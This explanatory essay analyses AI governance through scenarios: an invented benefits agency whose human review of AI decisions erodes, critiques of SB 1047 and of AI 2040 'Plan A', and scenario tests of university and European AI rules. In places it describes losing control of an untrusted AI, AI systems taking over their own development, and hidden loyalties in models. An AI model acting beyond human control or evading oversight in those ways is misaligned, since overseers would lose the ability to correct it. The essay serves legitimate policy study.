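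Medicine offers a disputed example of what pooling can reveal. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports on an analysis that combined 30 trials of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004. According to the analysis, the heart risk would have been apparent more than three years earlier if data from unpublished trials had been available. Merck called the methods flawed, and everyone who did the analysis had worked as a consultant for people suing the company. Even if the analysis was right, pooling only the published trials would not have revealed the risk that early.

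### Amending the rule

The tester now adds three things to the rule: a five-minute floor, a yearly rehearsal of leaving the vendor, and a shared error register.

The old trigger should stay because it would catch some drops that the floor would miss, such as a fall in approval time from 12 minutes to 5.5 in one year. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination to monitor product recommendations at a large American retailer, with separate checks for sudden and gradual changes.

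Acting when the average review time falls to five minutes is also too late if a reviewer needs at least five minutes. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) separates the point at which harm begins from the trigger for action, which has to come early enough for people to respond. If the agency needs a year to hire and train reviewers, and time per case is falling by 43.75% a year, it should act when the average reaches 5 ÷ 0.5625, or about 8.9 minutes. It would also have to check the average monthly, since a yearly check could use up half of that warning time.

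For the rehearsal, the agency spends one day a year deciding claims without the vendor's system and asks an outside firm to load the agency's records into another system. If this halved the yearly rise in switching costs to £1 million, the agency could still afford to leave the vendor up to year five, rather than only up to year two.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests having a manual process to fall back on if an AI system fails. If a claim takes 30 minutes without the AI, the agency's reviewers could handle 1,200 of the 3,000 daily cases in year zero, and fewer than 800 of 19,661 in year four. So the agency never had a full manual fallback, which a rehearsal in its first year would also have revealed.

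When the tester replays the same four years, even the five-minute floor triggers a review in year two, when, because of the rehearsals, switching would cost £6 million. The review helps only if the contract lets the agency leave that year, so the amended rule also needs the earlier break date.

### Attacking the amendments

A red team then looks for ways around the new rule. The floor is the easiest target, because managers can meet it on paper. The software could keep the approve button disabled for five minutes while the reviewer works on something else. An average can also hide rushed reviews. If half the cases get nine minutes and half get one, the average is still five. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for monitoring robots after deployment, objects to average scores for the same reason and sets limits by the worst confirmed result instead. A bad reading doesn't count until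 someone has confirmed it, since a faulty sensor could otherwise restrict a robot for good. The agency could similarly track the share of cases approved in under five minutes.

Data from American nursing homes show how people respond to a minimum number of minutes. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, put patients in its highest therapy category only if they received at least 720 minutes of therapy a week. *Medicare Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Transparency Data (CY2013)* (2016), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, shows that 65% of assessments in that category recorded between 720 and 730 minutes. This pattern developed over years, with the share of assessments between 720 and 739 minutes rising from 5% in 2005 to 33% in 2013, according to a CMS memo (2014). The figures don't prove that anyone falsified records, but they suggest the threshold influenced how much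 therapy patients got.

Managers could also lower the floor, and sometimes they should, for instance if a simpler form makes claims quicker to check. Naito would allow changes to a fixed reference point only through scheduled, published decisions, with a limit on the size of each change. That limit can repeat the original mistake, because small cuts add up. If the agency may cut the floor by at most 10% a year, a five-minute floor could fall to 3.28 minutes after four years without any cut breaking the rule. The rule therefore also needs a limit on the total change since year zero.

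Cost is a more serious problem. To give every case five minutes in year four, the agency would need 274 reviewers instead of 66. At £50,000 each, the extra staff would cost over £10 million a year. A cheaper option is to require approval only for refusals. If the AI recommends refusing a fifth of claims, the 66 reviewers would have six minutes per refusal, but if the trends continue, that would fall to about 3.4 minutes a year later. Nobody would check the claims the AI grants, and people who receive too much may have to pay it back. The vendor could also reduce the number of recorded refusals by having the AI request more information indefinitely instead.

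The agency could game the rehearsal by choosing a quiet day and simple claims, or by letting the vendor's staff help. An outside inspector should therefore choose the day and the claims.

The register could raise too many alarms or too few. By year four the agency handles more than six times as many cases, so the register will reach 25 linked errors much sooner even if the AI is no less accurate, and people may start to ignore it. The register also depends on people reporting errors. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious adverse drug reactions go unreported. If the five bodies entered only a tenth of the errors they saw, 60 errors would produce six entries and no alarm. The bodies also have to share claimants' records, which costs money and reduces claimants' privacy.

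### When the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers

The benign run has the same caseload, staff cuts and approval times, but the AI is more accurate than the human reviewers. Suppose reviewers working alone got 8% of claims wrong and the AI gets 3% wrong throughout. The five-minute floor is still triggered in year two, because it measures time, not accuracy. Whether that is a false alarm depends on which harm the test is meant to detect.

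| Harm | What happens in the benign run by year four |
|---|---|
| A claimant's risk of a wrong decision | Falls from 8% to 3% |
| Wrong decisions per day | Rise from 240 to about 590 if reviewers catch none |
| Claims that nobody has properly considered | Rise to nearly all of them |
| The agency can't tell if the AI gets worse | Depends on whether anyone checks its decisions independently |

Naito argues that where mistakes do severe harm, the total number of failures matters most, so a lower error rate is no defence if the number of cases grows faster than the error rate falls. This argument is only partly convincing for a benefits agency. With the year-four caseload, reviewers who still got 8% of cases wrong would have made about 1,570 mistakes a day. But an agency that served more people would look worse by this measure even if each person got better service.

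Claimants can be harmed if nobody properly considers their claim, even when the decision is right. Under UK law, decisions about welfare benefits have legal effects, and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, says that human review must be more than token. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the law treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks such involvement. A UK agency can make some decisions that way, but it must let people contest them and ask for a human to intervene, and stricter limits apply if it uses sensitive data such as health records. An agency that wrongly believed its approvals were meaningful might not give people these rights.

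Some evidence supports a benign run, but it comes from people who had time to think. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than unaided law students on every legal requirement. Students who used it, with up to ten minutes per case, were more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who didn't, and they caught most of its mistakes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with 4,681 cases in which child-protection workers saw an algorithm's predictions while deciding what to investigate. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries related to maltreatment, and the workers didn't simply follow the algorithm. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. So even with a better AI, the agency may lose some of the benefit of human review if it cuts approval time to 1.20 minutes.

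To tell the benign run from a failing one, the agency could have separate staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the AI's recommendations. Suppose an update in the failing run raises the AI's error rate from 3% to 8%. In a sample of 400 claims a month, the staff would find about 12 errors in the benign run and 32 in the failing one, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. At 30 minutes a claim, this would take fewer than two full-time reviewers. If the staff kept finding about 12 errors, the review in year two could reasonably recommend less routine approval and a better appeals process. If they found about 32, the agency would have grounds to suspend the system and would need the fallback it had rehearsed.

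## What weaknesses do written scenarios expose in AI policy proposals?

Unlike the benefits agency's red team, which looked for managers who would get round a rule, Neil Chilson looked for officials who would abuse one. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who once held a senior post at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). His *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024) examined SB 1047, California's bill on the largest AI models, shortly before the state legislature's final votes.

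The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol, to take "reasonable care" not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and to send the state statements of compliance. Chilson tested it with public choice theory, which assumes that officials respond to incentives as other people do. Enforcers build careers on big cases they can win. Companies often settle even when they think the law is on their side, because fighting costs more. When they settle, no court rules on the enforcer's reading of the law, so a very broad reading can last for years. The FTC settles most of its consumer-protection cases, usually on terms that bind the company for twenty years.

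### An ambitious prosecutor and a hostile regulator

In one of Chilson's two stories, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. A subcontractor had checked the code with a tool that ran partly on a leading developer's model. The failure costs $400 million, and a woman suffers kidney damage because her home dialysis machine won't restart. The prosecutor pursues the famous developer rather than the subcontractor, which has little money, or the security company, which built no model.

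The bill set a threshold of $500 million for some kinds of damage, but another clause covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". The prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable, and cites the damage itself as evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care. The developer has already filed its protocol and statements, so the prosecutor can search them for mistakes. In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff must set out a plausible case before getting the other side's documents.

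Chilson cites the precedent of Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC, reached after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. The FTC could allege a long list of procedural failings because Facebook was already under an earlier settlement. In Chilson's view, SB 1047 would have put a whole industry in that position before any company had done anything wrong.

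In the other story, there is no accident, but officials who want to stop AI development run the agency that administers the law. The bill required developers to submit their protocols but not to wait for approval. However, the state could investigate a protocol as soon as it arrived, demand more information and ask a court to halt development in the meantime. The agency could also issue guidance that interpreted "appropriate safeguards" as ruling out open models, use its rule-making power to cover more models, and use the audit rules to bring back requirements that legislators had deleted.

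The prosecutor's story is more convincing than the regulator's, which needs several officials to share an unusual aim and the courts to let them pursue it. Every step of the prosecutor's story relies on the bill's wording and an ordinary motive. The story also suggests a simple fix, which is to count a financial loss as comparable only if it reaches $500 million. But it covers only the prosecutor's actions. A developer rich enough to be worth suing can also afford to fight the case, and Chilson never describes how a judge would respond.

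According to Chilson, who opposed the bill, its supporters assumed that enforcers would be careful and that a law requiring reasonable conduct would punish only unreasonable conduct, and some mocked people who raised the risk of abuse. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, argued that developers could already be sued for negligence under existing law. This is a fair answer to the complaint about reasonable care, but not to the complaint that the bill would hand prosecutors a file to search. Supporters also said that the bill didn't impose strict liability (liability without fault). Chilson agreed, but expected the same people to demand a prosecution after any disaster.

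Legislators had already removed criminal penalties, fees on developers and a new regulatory division. Chilson says many of these changes addressed concerns that supporters had dismissed as fanciful. AI companies were also lobbying for changes, so it's hard to say how much the hypothetical scenarios influenced the outcome.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Neither of Chilson's stories includes that flaw. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, so Chilson's prosecutor would instead have to show that a company had broken its own published promises.

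Companies have a reason to promise less in their frameworks, and SB 53 lets them revise those frameworks if they publish the change and the reasons for it. A scenario of slow failure could follow one framework through six or seven revisions, each with a sensible reason. Readers could then consider who would compare the last version with the first.

### The case for scenario scrutiny

When the AI Futures Project argued for scenario scrutiny in October 2025, it cited Chilson's experiment and named six kinds of weakness that writing a scenario can reveal. The right-hand column of this table adds invented equivalents from an oversight rule.

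| Weakness | The group's example | Equivalent in an oversight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights: agreeable values with no plan attached | A call for democratic, multinational AI development | "Meaningful human control" with no staff or hours behind it |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers as in past automation, when AI can do the new jobs too | Approving a system once, like a bridge, when the vendor updates it every month |
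| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to advanced AI, with no idea what to do next | Letting officials overrule the system without saying who then handles the case |
| Optimistic assumptions | A treaty whose members never look for a way out | Managers who never raise the quota |
| Inconsistency | A pause that depends on technology nobody has built | A manual fallback that needs the staff a savings plan has cut |
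| Missing what matters | Liability law in a race between AI developers | A test of the system's accuracy, when the trouble is that nobody can refuse its advice |

The most detailed example is liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The group puts this policy into the world of *AI 2027*, its earlier forecast, where an American company uses an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold but isn't sure it can trust the system. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it stops. Liability may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma.

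A supporter of liability could reply that the real danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still be around to make developers pay. They could also reply that liability is only one part of a package. The group accepts both replies. It asks supporters of a modest policy to write a scenario in which that policy makes a difference, then say how likely the scenario is and how much they had to contrive its events.

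How well a policy performs depends heavily on the scenario used to test it. Liability does badly in a race between superpowers but might do well against slow failure. Robodebt ended because two people took the government to court. A benefits agency that had to compensate every claimant it wrongly refused would have a reason to keep its reviewers. A group that tested liability only against *AI 2027* could reject a rule that an ordinary public office needs.

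To test a scenario for optimistic assumptions, the group asks whether its world is in equilibrium. It allows exceptions for ignorance or failed coordination if the writer states them. One reader objected that national leaders often act from pride or whim, so applying the test to them would mislead. A writer can include pride among an actor's motives, but this weakens the test somewhat, because temperament can explain almost any convenient decision.

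Slow failure raises a different difficulty because the equilibrium can drift. Each year, no manager at the benefits agency could do better by acting differently, given that year's caseload and budget, yet after four years the reviewers have lost nine-tenths of their time. A writer therefore has to check for equilibrium at each date and then compare the results.

The group admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. Readers can't tell which details the writer is sure of or which ones the argument depends on, so critics may spend their time on trivia. A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can become more confident without clearing up their confusions, a worry that psychological research on vivid stories supports. The group thinks the biggest risk is that people will plan only for the future they have written down. It recommends outside reviewers and several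 scenarios with different starting points, but thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none. The group relies on its own experience of drafting and doesn't compare proposals that went through scrutiny with proposals that didn't.

### A proposal written as a scenario

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own proposal as a scenario. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from about 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his coauthors put the chance of governments doing something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if governments did, he estimates the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

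Alexander (2026), who contributed some of the writing for Plan A, explains its steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments agree to track down existing AI chips and move them, along with all new chips, into data centres that both sides can inspect. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI progress then continues up to a shared limit, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. They build superintelligence only once that work has succeeded, and the pause can continue past 2040 if it hasn't.

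Life during this slowdown would still change very fast. The economy grows by as much as 100% a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. A citizens' dividend replaces wages, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Alexander argues against going slower because arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, a country with hidden chips would eventually catch up, and cheaper computing would make cheating easier every year.

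Kokotajlo has since qualified the group's finding that an early pause would need verification technology. Inspectors could visit every data centre today and confirm by hand that the chips are cold and switched off. Switching off the chips would cut off paying customers, whereas verification devices costing a few billion dollars would let the companies keep serving them. The weakness the scenario exposed is therefore that an early pause without these devices would be very expensive, though possible.

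Kokotajlo reasons that whoever controls the AI systems that run the economy and the army controls nearly everything. To keep power from concentrating, Plan A lets several companies in several countries reach about the same level of AI capability. It also requires developers to publish how they train their systems, so that outsiders can look for a hidden loyalty to a president or a chief executive. Kokotajlo prefers publication to private audits because companies or governments could corrupt the auditors, but concedes that these measures would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

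The plan also tries to make the slowdown reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the old one. The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them without starting a war, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or gives the other a kill switch. If the deal fails, they destroy everything built since it began and return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

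Kokotajlo shares the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments will care less about citizens whose work they don't need. The plan's answer is the dividend and honest AI advisers that help voters notice and respond when they are losing power. In the scenario, voters also press politicians to take reliable lie-detector tests. The authors acknowledge that rulers could use the same tests to find and remove whistleblowers.

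Around 2040 in the scenario, people hand AI systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse a leader who attempts a coup. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion, one author conceded that it may be very hard to make AI systems philosophically competent enough for this role, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

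### Would the plan achieve its own aims?

The scenario doesn't fully meet the group's own standard because it exempts the United States, its most important actor, from the equilibrium test. Alexander explains that other countries follow their interests, including by trying to thwart the United States, while the United States is simply assumed to make only good choices.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the debate, describes a related criticism by Richard Ngo, who had advised on drafts. Ngo called the scenario selectively optimistic and said that readers couldn't tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Kokotajlo largely accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that the group could have been clearer. Everything apart from the main recommendations is supposed to be a prediction, and a supplement explains the difference. For instance,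 the group predicts that foreigners would get a smaller dividend than Americans, though it would prefer a more equal one.

Mowshowitz replies that any story has to choose one path, and that a good plan for a hard problem will always need some luck. That is a reason to tell a hopeful story, but it doesn't replace the missing test. Another version could have the United States sign the deal and then behave as it usually does. One reader of the group's announcement suggested that this might lead to the government taking over the AI companies. It would have strong reasons to do so if voters feared the companies and officials thought AI was a decisive weapon, and it already has legal powers it could use. The reader found no such scenario among those the group had considered.

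*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that neither country would give its main rival the power to wreck its economy without knowing what steps would come before that power was used.

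Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to include, that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even this arrangement would improve on an unrestrained race. The critic replied that the missing procedure would make countries less willing to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even start mutual destruction to gain an advantage. This is the most damaging practical objection, because it follows from letting each government pursue its own interests, as the group recommends.

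Critics also doubt that China would want the deal. In the scenario, China accepts because it is behind and fears what the leading country will do. The critique puts the American lead at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity generation and robots. Kokotajlo agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but noted that the United States would then have more.

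Officials can also explain away a danger that inspectors reveal. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system because they believe it's safe, probably in the early years, while they are inexperienced. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a complete shutdown, expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he also thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

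A commenter on the critique argued that any plan for spreading power has an otherwise identical version in which the people who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that version. The reply was that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be far better than one dictator. That's true, but it doesn't explain what would stop the governments from moving towards that version one clause at a time.

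### Objections to the aims

Other critics would oppose the plan even if it worked. They mainly fear surveillance, because inspectors could physically read almost everything that passes through a data centre. The plan promises some users that nobody will store their data, but it caps this fully private service at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. The cap for services without that promise is a million times higher, at 100 billion. The plan also bans further advanced models that people could run on their own machines.

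Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan could still work without the ban and with a much larger private share. If it could, the critics have found an improvement. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends chip controls by comparing them with the rules for controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison works for chip sales, but less well for the conversations that pass through the chips.

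The technologist Ramez Naam calls Plan A authoritarian in effect, though not in intent. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to it as central planning by an elite. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that regulators would ban only very dangerous lines of research, and that anyone could inspect the published evidence behind a ban. Public evidence would expose a bad decision, but overturning it would depend on courts and elections.

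Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks the critics are right if AI stays an ordinary technology and the proposal is closer to right if superintelligence is near, but he isn't sure which is true. He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur within a certain time. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have often ignored earlier red lines. The time limit could also exclude slow failures. If unemployment rose by two points a year, it would take more than a decade to reach the threshold, and by then the people who made the agreement might be out of office.

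### Which slow failures the stories reach

| Test | Incremental authority transfer | Vendor capture | Information fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilson's SB 1047 stories | Not covered: the power goes to human officials | Not covered | Not covered: the enforcer has the developer's filings |
| Examples in the case for scenario scrutiny | Touched on, in a race lasting months | Not covered | Not covered |
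| *AI 2040* | Partly covered, through lost jobs and a planned handover | Partly covered: no monopoly, but deep dependence on AI | Well covered for research, poorly for everyday use |

Chilson worried about an enforcer who does too much, but slow failures usually come from too little enforcement. One of the stories Chilson listed but did not write would have been much closer to a slow failure. In it, an auditor follows the letter of the law while keeping the client happy. Over ten annual audits, such a firm could accept slightly weaker evidence each year and still give the regulator a clean report every time.

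*AI 2040* treats the transfer of authority mainly as an event, in which people decide around 2040 that AI systems have earned their trust and hand over certain powers. But by then, voters and politicians have spent several years taking advice from systems that forecast better than they do. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, people have less reason to check the advice as it gets better. Real authority could therefore pass to the advisers well before 2040, even though humans still signed every law. A scenario could test this by recording how often a legislature rejects its AI advisers' recommendations, and whether anyone could still give reasons for doing so.

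The plan for reversing the slowdown has a similar weakness. Destroying the new computers would do more economic damage every year, which Kokotajlo sees as an advantage because it gives both countries more reason to keep the deal. But as the damage grows, the threat to destroy them also becomes less believable. By 2036 the new computers would be producing most of the income that people without jobs live on. The benefits agency was stuck with its vendor for the same reason, on a smaller scale. Having several AI companies to choose from would keep a country from depending on any one of them, but not from depending on AI. Destroying data centres would also not bring back the skills that people had stopped learning.

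Publication would do a lot to prevent information fragmentation among AI researchers. However, Kokotajlo would publish what happens in the data centres that train AI systems and keep customers' use of those systems private. The signs that people are losing influence would mostly be found in that private use, such as how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation or how many firms could still run without AI. Inspectors able to read customers' traffic could collect these figures, but that is the access privacy critics most want to prevent. One possible way round the conflict, suggested for other purposes, is an auditing program that answers a single agreed question and then deletes itself. It would detect a loss of influence only if someone thought to ask about a sign of it, such as how often people reject AI recommendations.

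## Where do existing rules and policy options break across a set of scenarios?

The stories about SB 1047 and *AI 2040* each follow a proposal through one course of events. A set of scenarios that differ in a controlled way can show more precisely where rules stop working. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested the published rules of five Australian universities against fifteen scenarios in which AI systems take on more and more authority.

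### Five universities and fifteen scenarios

The test covers all of each university's public rules, because one use of AI can fall under several of them. A privacy policy governs the data, an assessment procedure governs authorship, and a security standard governs passwords. All three may be sound and still leave nobody responsible for an AI agent that works across the systems they cover.

Poudyal collected 133 documents from the websites of the five universities in Western Australia. The number per university ranged from 17 for Edith Cowan to 38 for Curtin. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before any scoring. Binding rules took priority over guidance. When the documents seemed not to cover an issue, Poudyal searched the whole collection for synonyms and cross-references before recording a gap, and treated a gap as neither permission nor a ban.

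The scenarios cover five activities at three levels of AI involvement. Under assistance, a person keeps real control of the work. Under delegation, the AI carries out a limited task, while a person sets the goal and reviews the output. Under autonomous substitution, the AI has standing authority or acts across several settings, and people review little of its work as it happens.

For each university and scenario, Poudyal gave a score from 0 to 3 to each of six links in a chain that runs from recognising the case to reviewing the rules. This produced 450 scores across 75 cases.

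| Link | What it requires | Cases in which it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The documents cover this use of AI | 15 |
| Authority | A named person can decide, with stated criteria and a set process | 50 |
| Coherence | The rules that apply don't contradict one another | 0 |
| Procedure | An affected person can find out what to do next | 13 |
| Safeguards | The main rights and risks have protection and a remedy | 19 |
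| Adaptation | Someone reviews the rules as AI changes | 0 |

A case passed if the rules settled it, with top marks for scope, authority, procedure and safeguards, or if they left it to what Poudyal calls structured discretion, in which a named person applies stated criteria through a procedure that allows review or appeal. A case failed if any one element broke down, however good the others were. For example, a case that scored 1 for authority and 3 for everything else would average 2.67 out of 3 and still fail, because no one would have clear power to decide the student's case.

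### Where the universities' rules ran out

The rules settled six of the 75 cases and left 14 to structured discretion. The other 55 had no complete route to an accountable decision. The table shows how many of the five universities passed in each scenario.

| Activity | Assistance | Delegation | Autonomous substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed work | Help with drafting: 2 | Producing an assignment: 4 | Completing a semester's work: 0 |
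| Representing a student | Private help in lectures: 0 | Attending in the student's place: 0 | Handling the student's appeal: 0 |
| Group work | Helping a group: 4 | Delegated collaboration: 0 | Autonomous collaboration: 0 |
| Research | Summarising literature: 5 | Producing synthetic evidence: 0 | Autonomous research: 0 |
| Lasting integration | Memory within one course: 5 | Profile across courses: 0 | Agent across university systems: 0 |
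| Total | 16 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

All four passes under delegation involve assessed work, which universities regulated first when students began to use generative AI. More universities could handle an assignment that an AI had produced than one it had helped to draft. A plausible reason is that a rule about AI-written work is easier to state than a limit on how much an AI may help with a draft. Without assessed work, the passes would fall from 14 of 20 to none as soon as a person delegated the task.

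Existing rules failed to cover representing a student, even at the lowest level. The universities had rules on privacy, attendance and appeals, but even together they gave no procedure to someone who wanted to use AI in a lecture.

The most common fault was thin authority, where the documents named a responsible role but didn't give it adequate criteria or a process. This occurred in 50 of the 75 cases. Every case had a named role, including all 25 cases of autonomous substitution, so a check for named roles alone would have passed them all. Appointing another officer or committee would therefore help little unless the university also said how they should decide and how someone could challenge the result. Poudyal points out that these elements sometimes exist in separate documents, so cross-references and a standard request form may be enough to connect them.

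The breakpoint in this test is the lowest level at which a link clearly breaks, and the failure signature is the list of all the links that broke there. The signature helps show how big the repair will be. In 30 of the 50 cases with thin authority, nothing else had clearly broken. The other 20 had 47 further breaks, an average of more than two each, and would need much more than an extra clause.

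None of the failures happened because rules contradicted each other. A committee comparing the universities' principles would have found them largely consistent and could have concluded that the universities were well prepared.

### How much the scoring shaped the result

One person, Poudyal, wrote the scenarios, scored all 75 cases in a main phase of fifteen days and then audited the scores. Fixing the scoring rules in advance stops a researcher from changing them to get a better result, but doesn't correct a consistent tendency to be harsh or lenient. In 50 cases, the result depended on the difference between a 1 and a 2 for authority, which is a matter of judgement. Poudyal also checked the scenarios for plausibility and relevance, but every scenario that stayed in the set scored 15 or 16 out of 16, so these scores are little help in judging which were better.

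The authority link also has a stricter threshold than the others, breaking at a score of 1 while scope, procedure and safeguards break only at 0. If authority broke only at 0, the number of clear failures would fall from 50 to 20. The other 30 would join five cases that Poudyal already classes as near misses, in which no link clearly broke but the route was incomplete. The total without a complete route would stay at 55, because a pass requires at least 2 for authority. Poudyal says that others need to test both the scoring and the thresholds.

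Public documents may make a university look worse than it is, because staff may have internal procedures or deal sensibly with a new case that no rule covers. Poudyal also sampled only five universities in one state, to demonstrate the method and not to represent the country.

For slow failure, the opposite error matters more: passing a rule that has stopped working. Suppose the invented licensing office publishes a rule that names the approving official, lists the criteria, sets out the procedure and offers an appeal. The rule could earn full marks in its first year. It could earn them again in its fourth because the documents haven't changed, even though the official now has thirty seconds per file. A test of documents can find a rule that was incomplete from the start, but it can't show whether staff still have time to follow the rule properly.

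### Turning the levels into a history

The three levels are also separate cases, not three points in time. The test doesn't cover how a university would get from one to the next, and Poudyal describes autonomous substitution as a stress condition, not a forecast. The average scores for all six links are lower at the highest level than at the lowest, but this compares different uses of AI under the same documents and doesn't show that anyone's control has declined.

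The results suggest it would be worth writing a history in which an AI system's memory spreads from one course to many. All five universities could govern a system that remembers a student's work within one course, but none could govern a profile that follows the student across courses. In an invented scenario, a university approves a course assistant after a proper review. Two years later, the vendor adds a feature that shares the assistant's memory between courses and turns it on by default. The product's name and contract stay the same, so nobody applies for a new approval. A student who objects to the profile is told to ask a lecturer, but each lecturer sees only one course.

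A scheduled review might catch this a year or two late. A trigger that required a new review whenever a tool gained access to another system's data would catch it sooner, as long as the vendor had to announce the change. Poudyal recommends combining scheduled reviews with such triggers and giving each an owner. No university's documents earned full marks for adaptation in any of the 75 cases, although none had so little provision that the link counted as broken.

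Repeating the test after each policy change would show whether the breakpoint had moved. To detect slow failure, a university would also have to record what happens in practice, such as how many people used the route and how often a decision-maker refused a request.

### Twenty policies for five futures

While Poudyal varied what AI does inside one kind of institution, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, varies the world around institutions. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI progress stalls. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete for a decisive lead. In "Diplomacy", governments cooperate after a frightening incident. In "Take-off", AI systems take over their own development. Each scenario has two endings.

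Two of the slow failures appear on a very large scale in these scenarios. In "Silicon blackmail", one ending of "Big AI", office workers depend on the tools of five American companies because they have no workable alternative. The three companies still operating in Europe hint that they might leave, but the European Commission refuses to weaken its rules. Within weeks, American companies start to pause their services. In "Take-off", people still hold leadership posts in 2030, but their job is to approve what AI systems recommend. A year earlier they sometimes overruled the systems, but most have since learned that the AI is nearly always right.

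The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* uses the same five scenarios to choose policies for Europe. The team began with more than forty candidates. Seven staff members separately rated each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. The team flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more of them saw a serious downside in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred. Twenty policies made the final list.

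Several of them deal with dependence on suppliers or with capacity that is split among European countries.

| Policy | What it would change | Most useful in | Least useful in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay | Officials could judge suppliers' claims themselves | Take-off, Arms Race | Plateau |
| Create zones with fast permits for data centres | Europe would have more than its present 5% or so of the world's AI computing power | Arms Race, Take-off | Plateau |
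| Build high-security data centres | Governments could run sensitive systems under their own control | Arms Race, Take-off | Plateau |
| Map dependencies in the chip industry | The EU would know who relies on whom before a dispute | Arms Race, Big AI | Plateau |
| Recognise other member states' approvals of AI systems | Companies would face fewer separate national rules | Plateau, Big AI | Arms Race |
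| Work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India | Countries could bargain with suppliers together | Arms Race, Big AI | Take-off |

Most of the fragmentation here is in markets, money and expertise, and only a little is in information. The clearest exceptions are the chip map, which would require companies to supply data, and a proposal for tamper-evident logs of how developers train AI systems.

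None of the twenty policies directly protects officials' ability to overrule AI systems they use every day. One of them, AI-powered cyber defence, could even speed up the transfer of authority to AI systems. The team rates it as useful in all five scenarios because attacks increasingly happen faster than people can respond, but a defence that is fast enough must make many decisions before anyone can check them. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a misconfigured or compromised defensive system would itself be a valuable target, and recommends constant red-teaming. A test for slow failure would also check whether anyone could still defend the network without the system after five years.

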